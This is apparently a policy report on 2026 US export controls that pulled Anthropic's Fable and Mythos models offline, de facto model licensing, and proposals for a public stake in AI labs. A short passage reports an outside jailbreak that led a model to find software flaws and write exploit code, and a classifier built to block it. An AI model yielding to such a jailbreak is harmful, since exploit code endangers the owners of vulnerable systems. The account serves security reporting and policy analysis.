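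Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the order. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026).

Under a doctrine called the deemed export, a company that hands controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States has legally exported it to that person's home country. Lutnick's order therefore covered Anthropic's foreign engineers and the foreign staff of its American customers. It applied to everyone except US citizens and lawful permanent residents.

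A website can usually detect which country a user is in, but not the user's nationality. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Anthropic therefore cut off all users. Even a check that wrongly admitted only one in a thousand foreign users would have led to 50,000 unlicensed exports if 50 million of them had tried to log in.

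Amodei called Lutnick that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Officials had already asked Anthropic to withdraw the models for all users, but had no obvious law to make it do so. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concludes that they used the rule about foreigners to block Americans too.

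### Getting the models back

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 June | Senior Anthropic engineers are in Washington for talks |
| 16 June | The talks stall, and Bloomberg publishes Lutnick's letter |
| 17 June | Trump, Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman attend the G7 summit in France |
| 18 June | Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House ask Lutnick to justify the order |
| 23 June | Legion Legaltech, a company, sues the government over the order |
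| 24 June | Altman tells OpenAI's staff that GPT-5.6 will have a limited release |
| 26 June | Lutnick lets approved organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI previews GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores access |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

The technical dispute was about how much the jailbreak proved. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese lab Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, and reports that all eight could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but a group of outside experts also wrote to the administration that other leading models had the same problem. Anthropic had shown Amazon's report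 to Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, who told Axios that the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless programming requests more often. The US official told Axios that the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing office, had judged Anthropic's first changes inadequate and made the company go further.

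Besides a better safeguard, the government got Anthropic's promise of earlier access to models that matter for national security, staff to work beside government testers, prompt warnings about serious jailbreaks, and a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research. Some of this extended work the two sides were already doing. Still, the government had invested nothing in Anthropic, and it was getting computing power and expert labour from the company when the company needed its permission to sell.

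Permission also came with conditions. When Lutnick let selected organisations back onto Mythos, he reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). His letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement. Yet Anthropic announced the same day that it was still coordinating with the government over which other American and foreign partners could have Mythos.

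### OpenAI waits

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American lab ahead of a launch, and quotes a source who attributed it to the model's "Mythos-like" capability. Lutnick wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model.

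OpenAI began by giving about 20 companies access to GPT‑5.6 Sol. It wrote in its public announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, that it had told the government about their participation. Altman was blunter in a staff memo obtained by The Information, writing that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI said publicly that this arrangement shouldn't become the long-term default.

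CAISI ran more tests, and the public got the model 13 days after the preview began. Altman later said OpenAI had made many changes during the talks, according to Fortune (2026), but didn't say what they were. When reporters described the outcome as a green light, a White House official objected, telling Axios, "No such permission is required or granted" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026).

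That is legally correct, but OpenAI had just watched the government force a competitor's model off the market, and treating the request as optional would have been reckless. The GPT-5.6 case is therefore a clear example of de facto licensing, in which companies wait for government approval before release although no law requires it. The Fable order, by contrast, formally required a licence, though its legal basis was doubtful.

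### Did Commerce have the authority?

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a single company, confidentially and without a public rule, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds problems with both provisions he cited. One concerns military intelligence users from certain countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered all foreigners, including British and Japanese customers. Lutnick also did not explain what military intelligence use he had in mind. The other provision allows interim controls on emerging technology. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), the four House members asked whether Commerce had followed that provision's consultation and public notice steps.

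The harder legal question is whether a chatbot's user receives an export. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology. Someone who downloaded Fable's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would probably have received the technology, but a user who types a question receives only an answer. Commerce decided in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, and it has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules.

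The government's best reply is that access may gradually leak the technology through the kind of distillation Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of. But the deemed-export rule expressly excludes the version of a program that runs on a computer, even though engineers can reconstruct the source code from it. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested that an individual answer could count as controlled technology if it helped someone build a controlled item, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers.

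Anthropic might also have relied on an exception for widely distributed software, or on the First Amendment, since courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Fortune that the order was "on very shaky legal ground". The administration had weakened its position a year earlier by scrapping a Biden-era rule that would have added model weights to the list of controlled items.

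Even if Anthropic was right, suing might not have helped it much. Federal law exempts most export-control decisions from the usual procedures for challenging an agency in court. When Anthropic sued in March over the Pentagon's designation, the injunction took 24 days to take effect. At that speed, a suit filed on Monday 15 June would have restored the models on 9 July, eight days later than negotiation did.

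### Rules that only some companies have read

The executive order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary review, and they finished on time. But in August, *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the White House wouldn't disclose what was in the framework, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

A lawsuit has since revealed its title and length. Protect Democracy, a campaign group, sued for the records, and the government replied on 30 October that it would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list of records that the government had to file with its refusal. The list includes a seven-page document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", which the government is withholding on several grounds, including the exemption for classified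 information.

After officials met the large technology companies on 4 August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the review won't apply to cheaper models that anyone can download. But developers of open models were largely absent from the preview, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). A start-up that hasn't seen the text can't easily tell whether it qualifies for the exemption, whereas OpenAI or Google can plan around the rules months ahead. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right have asked the White House to publish the text.

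Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the government published the tests for hacking ability, a developer could train a model to score just below the threshold. But that doesn't justify keeping companies and the public from knowing how long a review lasts, who makes the decision or how to appeal.

The administration has been more open about the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments signed with Trump on 29 September. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls, which the auditors will presumably check, are due a month later, by 31 January 2027.

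The accord is voluntary, as was the review of GPT-5.6. A company that signed it and then failed to hire an auditor would break no law, but it would have to consider how officials might treat its next model.

### The NSA and cryptography

In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret. Any further work was to go through a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found.

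OpenAI and Anthropic replied on 5 December in a *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*. They said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop people using their models to develop new attacks, and that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs.

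The request goes further than the review of new models because it concerns what the labs may study, not only what they may sell. It is also easier to resist, since a lab that continues its research loses no customers, at least until its next model needs a review. If the government turned to export controls, it would probably have a stronger case than it had with Fable. Sharing unpublished technical findings with a foreign colleague is much closer to the traditional idea of releasing technology than answering a chatbot user's question is.

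### Security, licensing or punishment?

Anthropic had made much of the case for government action. It describes Mythos 5 as better than all but the most skilled human experts at finding and exploiting software flaws, and in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a clear and fair law. A successful jailbreak of such a model deserves attention even if the first result is minor, because later results could be serious. One official also told Axios that the government needed time to strengthen its own defences.

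But officials left the other eight models on sale. If a hacker could get the same help from Kimi or an older Claude, removing Fable protected nobody from what Amazon had found. The administration answered that no other model reached the level of Mythos. That argument supports caution about what someone might find later, and it would have justified a quiet week of joint testing at least as well as a 90-minute ultimatum.

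People who suspect retaliation point to the Pentagon dispute and to the officials' own words. "They screwed us," one told Axios in a June 2026 article of that name, adding that everybody had called Anthropic a bad actor. But officials also had a newer grievance about security. Fortune, citing The Washington Post, reports that Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get Mythos, got approval, and then added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Press accounts identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any such link. The NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out.

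The delay of GPT-5.6 is the best evidence that the order against Anthropic was not purely retaliation, because OpenAI was on much better terms with the White House and still had to wait. *The US now has a de facto model licensing system* (Lee, 2026) treats the delay as showing that Anthropic was not a special case. However, OpenAI had weeks of discussion before its launch, while Anthropic got an order after its model was already in use. A real worry about hacking probably prompted the intervention against Anthropic, and the company's bad relations with the White House probably made it harsher.

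The process would be a bad one under either motive. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), nobody, including the administration, knows what a company must do to get approval. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* warns that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's outputs, or hold up one lab's model while approving a rival's. These abuses are hypothetical, and the think tank is a longstanding opponent of Trump. But it accepts that another administration might have acted against Mythos, and it proposes a modest remedy, a temporary power to restrict models with mandatory disclosure and review by the courts.

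### Why permission matters more than purchases

At the rate it reported in May 2026, Anthropic was earning about $129 million a day. An order that covered all its models would have cost it as much as its $200 million Pentagon contract was worth in less than two days, and about $2.4 billion over 19 days. The actual loss must have been far smaller, because Anthropic's older models stayed available and Fable had been on sale for only four days.

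Even so, the order was more dangerous to Anthropic than the Pentagon's designation, because nobody could buy the models while they were offline. Under the designation, most private customers could still buy them. A new model also earns the most before competitors catch up, so a delay of a few weeks does lasting damage. Fortune called the controls an existential threat to Anthropic, which was then preparing to go public.

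The James Madison Institute had predicted this result before June, arguing that if the White House controls release, it can keep a lab from earning revenue and extract concessions.

### What foreign customers learned

Customers outside the United States lost Fable in less than five hours, though they had done nothing to cause the dispute. Some organisations abroad had been using Mythos to find flaws in their own systems. On 26 June, Lutnick reopened access to Mythos only for the entities he had approved.

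Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that leaders at the G7 summit that month talked about "tech sovereignty", the ability to manage without American companies. The order also undercut the administration's programme to sell American AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to Trump, told Axios that the abrupt withdrawal showed that decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind that programme. The risk consultancy RANE (2026) expected the restrictions to help Chinese competitors develop and sell their models.

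So far these are forecasts and speeches. Anthropic's revenue kept growing quickly through the third quarter, so customers as a whole did not leave. The company could still have lost business in particular countries, and a government or bank that wants another supplier may take a year or more to switch.

A second American supplier gives such a customer only limited protection, because Washington could restrict both suppliers. An open model is safer in this respect, because no foreign government can switch off a copy the customer has downloaded. Several of the best open models are Chinese.

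## The proposal that the US government own part of the labs

The government owned no shares in Anthropic when it forced two of the company's models off the market in June 2026. That month, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50% stake in the largest AI companies, and President Trump also talked about giving Americans a stake. OpenAI has suggested a 5% stake. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no such law, and no lab had announced a deal to hand over shares.

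### OpenAI's 5%

Sam Altman first pitched a government stake to the Trump administration in early 2025. OpenAI's policy paper *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (April 2026) called for a public wealth fund.

Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* summarises a 2 July Financial Times report that Altman wanted every leading American lab to give 5% of its equity to a fund like Alaska's, which invests the state's oil income and pays residents a yearly dividend. Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would join. According to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor*, a person familiar with the talks called them very preliminary.

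Altman says the aim is to share the gains from AI. An investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that the proposal looked more like a "political move" to win favour. The report came six days after OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 at the government's request, but Altman had raised the idea more than a year before that dispute.

### The Sanders bill

Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (S. 4825) would, according to his summary, impose a one-time tax of 50% of a company's equity, payable in shares. It would apply to companies with at least $200 million a year in receipts from AI services, computing infrastructure, data centres or advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them, so Google would have to split off its AI business, and SpaceX would have to separate xAI from its rocket business.

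The shares would go into a sovereign wealth fund, an investment fund owned by a government. Seven commissioners would run it and use its votes to block decisions they thought harmful. The president would nominate them from a list that Congress supplied, with no more than four from one party.

*Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah, 2026) attributes the idea of a tax paid in stock to two legal scholars, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz. Their version would give the public only limited governance rights.

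Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told Sanders he couldn't support 50% but wanted to work with him on the general idea. The bill had no cosponsors when Sanders introduced it, and Roll Call (2026) described it as unlikely to pass under Republican control of Congress. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and Sanders would have to reintroduce it.

### The White House and Anthropic

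Trump has said much less about how his plan would work. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him telling reporters on 5 June, "You make them a partnership in this revolution." According to Semafor, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put any shares into Trump Accounts, which are investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a wealth fund. The Congressional Research Service found that the White House had published no details by July.

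Executives at Microsoft and Meta responded coldly. A source told Reuters in July that the administration and Anthropic had not discussed a stake (Freifeld and Alper).

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes different measures for different levels of unemployment. At about 5%, the first step is to let more people have investment accounts like the Trump Accounts and to let those accounts hold stakes in AI companies. At 10%, the priority is better unemployment insurance. The company would turn to new taxes, basic income, wealth funds or equity sharing only if unemployment reached unprecedented levels.

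Dario Amodei has separately suggested funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising the capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). Sanders's summary overstates Anthropic's position by crediting it with proposing national wealth funds. The fund appears in an earlier list of ideas that Anthropic said were not necessarily its own positions.

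| Plan | Public share | Votes | Who would hold the shares | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% of each leading lab, as a gift | Not disclosed | A fund like Alaska's | No agreement announced |
| S. 4825 | 50%, compulsory | Yes, with board seats | A federal fund under seven commissioners | Introduced, not passed |
| White House | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Trump Accounts or a wealth fund | No published plan |
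| Anthropic | None specified | None specified | Individual accounts at first | A policy proposal |

### What each American would get

At OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion, a 5% stake was worth $42.6 billion, or about $125 for each of 340 million Americans. A fund that paid out 4% of that each year would give each person about $5.

The sum grows if more labs join and their prices rise, but it stays small:

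| | 5% of OpenAI, March valuation | 5% of OpenAI and Anthropic, November valuations | 50% under S. 4825, sponsor's valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the shares | $42.6 billion | $137.5 billion | $7 trillion |
| Value per American | $125 | $404 | $20,600 |
| Annual payout rate | 4% | 4% | 5% |
| Annual payment each | $5 | $16 | $1,029 |

Alaska can pay meaningful dividends because it has about $89 billion for roughly 740,000 residents, or $120,000 each. That is nearly a thousand times as much per person as a 5% stake in OpenAI would have provided in March.

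The $7 trillion estimate comes from *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, by Senator Bernie Sanders' office, and implies that the companies are worth $14 trillion. OpenAI and Anthropic were worth about $1.8 trillion together in June, so a half stake in each would have supplied only 13% of the fund. The rest would have to come from much larger companies, such as chipmakers and cloud providers. Investors have never priced many of those companies' AI businesses separately, so the estimate is very uncertain.

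### Why a valuation isn't cash

A company's valuation is the price per share in a recent sale multiplied by the total number of shares. Nobody has offered to buy the whole company at that price. A fund also receives cash only when it sells shares or a company pays dividends, and the labs are spending their money on computing. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute told Semafor not to expect normal dividends "for a very long time".

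The Sanders fund would therefore have to raise most of its $350 billion a year by selling shares. That is nearly four times Anthropic's record public offering and three times the current annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Selling that many shares would probably push the price down.

They would also use up the public's stake, as Avi-Yonah points out. If the fund sold 5% of its shares each year, its ownership after t years would be

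50% × 0.95^t

The fund would own about 30% of the companies after ten years and about 24% after 14. It could keep its dollar value if share prices rose about 5.3% a year, but its voting power would still fall. The bill is meant to provide both a large dividend and lasting public control, but paying the dividend would reduce that control over time.

The sponsors say that the companies would bear any losses, which is true in that the government would have paid nothing for its shares. But if share prices halved, the dividend would halve too, and families or health programmes that had come to rely on it would lose $175 billion a year.

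The small plan has the opposite problem, because taxes could easily raise the same money. A 4% payout on the original $42.6 billion would be $1.7 billion a year, and a tax of about 1.5% on OpenAI's and Anthropic's current sales would raise as much.

### What shares would add to the government's power

The government can stop a lab from selling a model without owning shares in it. Voting shares would give the government a say in decisions that regulators rarely make, such as who runs a company and what it builds next. A shareholder can also vote against a director for almost any reason, whereas a regulator has to base its decisions on a law, and the company can challenge them in court.

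The power of the votes would depend on each company's rules. Even the 50% plan might not give the fund control of Anthropic, because the founders' special share outvotes all the others on most matters. If the fund received half of the other shares, it would have about 25% of the votes. At OpenAI, the nonprofit's power over the board would be a similar obstacle. S. 4825 would give the government board seats, but the bill would need very firm wording to override these arrangements.

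Avi-Yonah wants a golden share like the one in U.S. Steel because he sees regulation as the best reason for public ownership. Such a share would give officials much more power than OpenAI's proposal would, even if the share paid nothing.

A board seat would also give the government more information. The labs already let government testers see some models early, but directors also see budgets, contracts and research plans. Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, worry that ownership could become a back door to users' data. Owning shares doesn't automatically give the government a right to customers' conversations, but a board with government members might be less willing to refuse a request for them.

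Foreign customers might not trust such assurances. Quartz calls this "the Huawei problem in reverse", because allies could start asking the same questions about American labs that Washington has asked about Huawei. They already had reason to ask after losing access to Fable in June.

### Would an owner regulate gently?

Ownership would give officials a reason to protect the labs' value. *The Shareholder's Brake*, a newsletter essay by scenarica, argues that this conflict of interest is worse in AI than in banking. A bank's regulator and its shareholders both want it to stay solvent, but an AI regulator may have to block a lab's most valuable product. The essay slightly overstates the contrast, since bank shareholders often want more risk than regulators do, but its point about AI is sound. If the government had owned 5% of OpenAI when officials were deciding whether to delay GPT-5.6, a delay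 could have reduced the value of the government's stake.

The 21% tax on corporate profits already gives the government a share of any profit the labs make. A 5% shareholder owns 5% of what remains after tax, or about 4% of pre-tax profit. OpenAI's plan would therefore raise the public's total share of pre-tax profit from 21% to about 25%, and the Sanders plan would raise it to about 60%.

Government ownership may have a larger political effect than the percentages imply. A share price changes daily, and a president can boast about it, as Trump did with Intel, whereas tax receipts arrive slowly and are hard to pick out in the budget.

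Research on public ownership gives some support to the worry that the government would regulate labs less strictly if it owned part of them. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro found that publicly owned American facilities broke clean air and drinking water laws more often than private ones but were less likely to be penalized. Public bodies owned those facilities entirely, so a small stake in a lab might have a much weaker effect.

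General Motors is a closer case but doesn't settle the question. Federal safety officials decided not to open an investigation into a deadly ignition fault in 2010, when the government was GM's largest shareholder, but they had made the same decision in 2007, when the government owned no GM stock.

The other fear is that the government would bail out the labs. Senator Elizabeth Warren warned the White House in November 2025 against rescuing OpenAI or its competitors, and Quartz reports that she thinks government ownership would be a powerful reason to rescue them. Sebastian Mallaby makes a related argument in the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*. Mallaby thinks Altman wants to show investors that the government is on OpenAI's side and will help it win business.

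Lenders seem to take such signals seriously only in bad times. *Government Ownership and the Cost of Debt* (Ginka Borisova, Veljko Fotak and colleagues, 2015) examined bonds from listed companies in 43 countries. Companies with government shareholders usually paid more to borrow than other companies, which the researchers link to political interference in investment. During the financial crisis, these companies paid less, apparently because lenders expected governments to rescue them.

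But a government can rescue a company without owning part of it first. The US government had no stake in GM or the insurer AIG before the 2008 crisis, and it ended up with about 60% of GM and 92% of AIG. S. 4825 forbids using the fund's money for bailouts, but Congress could spend other money. Whether a lab gets rescued probably depends more on its size and its debts to other companies than on whether the government holds 5% of its shares.

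In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026), Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders propose that the government take over the labs if private investors give up on them. The public would at least get ownership in return for rescuing the labs.

### A fund without votes

Supporters of a public stake can answer many of these objections by proposing that the government hold only non-voting shares. Congress could put the shares in an independent fund, require it to publish its accounts and bar officials from directing it. The government's bank stakes in 2008 were mostly non-voting and temporary to avoid such objections.

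Norway's oil fund, which supporters often cite, invests only abroad and may not hold more than 10% of a company's voting shares. Norway therefore doesn't regulate most of the companies its fund invests in. An American AI fund would lack this protection because the US government regulates the companies the fund would partly own.

A fund without votes would also still give politicians a motive to protect the labs, because voters would receive its dividends. The larger the dividend, the more it would help households and the stronger this political pressure would be. If every American received $1,000 a year from AI shares, a president who delayed a profitable model would be cutting voters' income, whereas hardly anyone would notice a cut to a dividend of $5 a year.

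Bessent's idea is to give the shares to individual accounts, so officials would not hold or manage them. Families would still want share prices to rise, but many already do because their pensions hold shares in AI companies.

### Minority state shareholders elsewhere

Some of the best evidence on small government stakes comes from Brazil. *Leviathan as a Minority Shareholder* (Carlos Inoue, Sergio Lazzarini and Aldo Musacchio, 2013) studied listed companies in which the national development bank had bought shares. The stakes were associated with higher returns on assets, and with more investment by companies that had good opportunities but little access to capital. The benefits shrank as Brazil's financial institutions developed.

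OpenAI and Anthropic operate in the world's deepest capital market and would receive no money under any of these plans, so they have little reason to expect the same benefits. They would have to be rewarded in some other way, such as through friendlier policy. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan* (2026), Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue that the companies expect such a reward, and they recommend energy taxes and publicly developed AI instead of government stakes.

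Brazil also shows how a government can combine small holdings. In 2011 the government used shares held by its development bank and by the pension funds of state companies to help push out Roger Agnelli, chief executive of the mining company Vale. It had criticised him for layoffs and for investing too little in steel.

A company can also influence a government that owns part of it. The German state of Lower Saxony has 20% of the votes in Volkswagen. In 2015 the state's premier, Stephan Weil, let Volkswagen check a speech about its diesel emissions scandal before he gave it. He said he wanted to get the facts right. Few politicians would do this for a company their government didn't partly own.

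### What Congress and the courts would have to allow

Even a gift of shares would probably need a new law. The Intel deal used money from the CHIPS Act, but the labs have no such grants for officials to convert into shares. The Constitution also lets the Treasury pay out money only when Congress has authorised it, so the president couldn't start an annual dividend alone. Trump Accounts can currently hold only index funds, which is a further obstacle to Bessent's version. A House bill to renew the Defense Production Act would create a legal framework for government stakes in general, according to the Council on Foreign Relations podcast.

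A compulsory transfer would face a constitutional challenge. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property without just compensation. Huddleston and DeHaven cite the law professor Ilya Somin, who argues that seizing half of a company's stock is confiscation even if Congress calls it a tax.

Somin can cite in support the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in Horne v. Department of Agriculture, which held that the government couldn't make raisin growers hand over part of their crop, 47% in one year, without paying for it. Sanders's lawyers could reply that the raisin programme was not a tax, that Congress has very broad power to tax, and that courts have seldom treated a tax as a taking. But a tax that a company can pay only by handing over half of its equity would be new, and it is hard to predict how courts would rule.

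If the government lost, it would have to pay for the shares or give them up. Paying would cost $7 trillion at the sponsor's valuation, about as much as the federal government spends in a year.

A lab's genuine consent would avoid the takings problem. Huddleston and DeHaven doubt that any lab could bargain on ordinary terms with a government that controls its contracts, permits and antitrust cases. After June 2026, that list could also include its product launches. If directors gave away 5% of a lab for nothing, its other shareholders might also sue, as one of Intel's has done.

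### The free-market objection

In the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Adam Thierer rejects every version of public ownership. He calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing deals "soft" nationalisation. He thinks both would replace competition with political decisions about which companies and technologies deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone.

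His argument is persuasive against a government that owns part of one lab, because officials would then gain when that lab's rivals lost. It is weaker against a fund that owns the same percentage of every lab, because the fund would have no reason to favor one over another. The fund could still prefer high prices and few new competitors, since it would profit from the industry as a whole.

Huddleston and DeHaven compare AI today to the internet in 1996, and ask what would have happened if the government had invested in Yahoo or MySpace as its champion. S. 4825 would partly avoid the mistake of backing only today's leaders, because the government would also take shares in any new company that reached $200 million in AI sales.

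That threshold creates a different problem, because people who invest in a start-up before it reaches $200 million would expect to lose half of their shares and so would pay about half as much for them. The founders would have to sell twice as many shares to raise the same money. Anthropic probably crossed that threshold in 2024, when investors valued it at about $18 billion and it was still far behind OpenAI in sales. This law would have made it harder for Anthropic to pay for the models that later made it OpenAI's strongest competitor.
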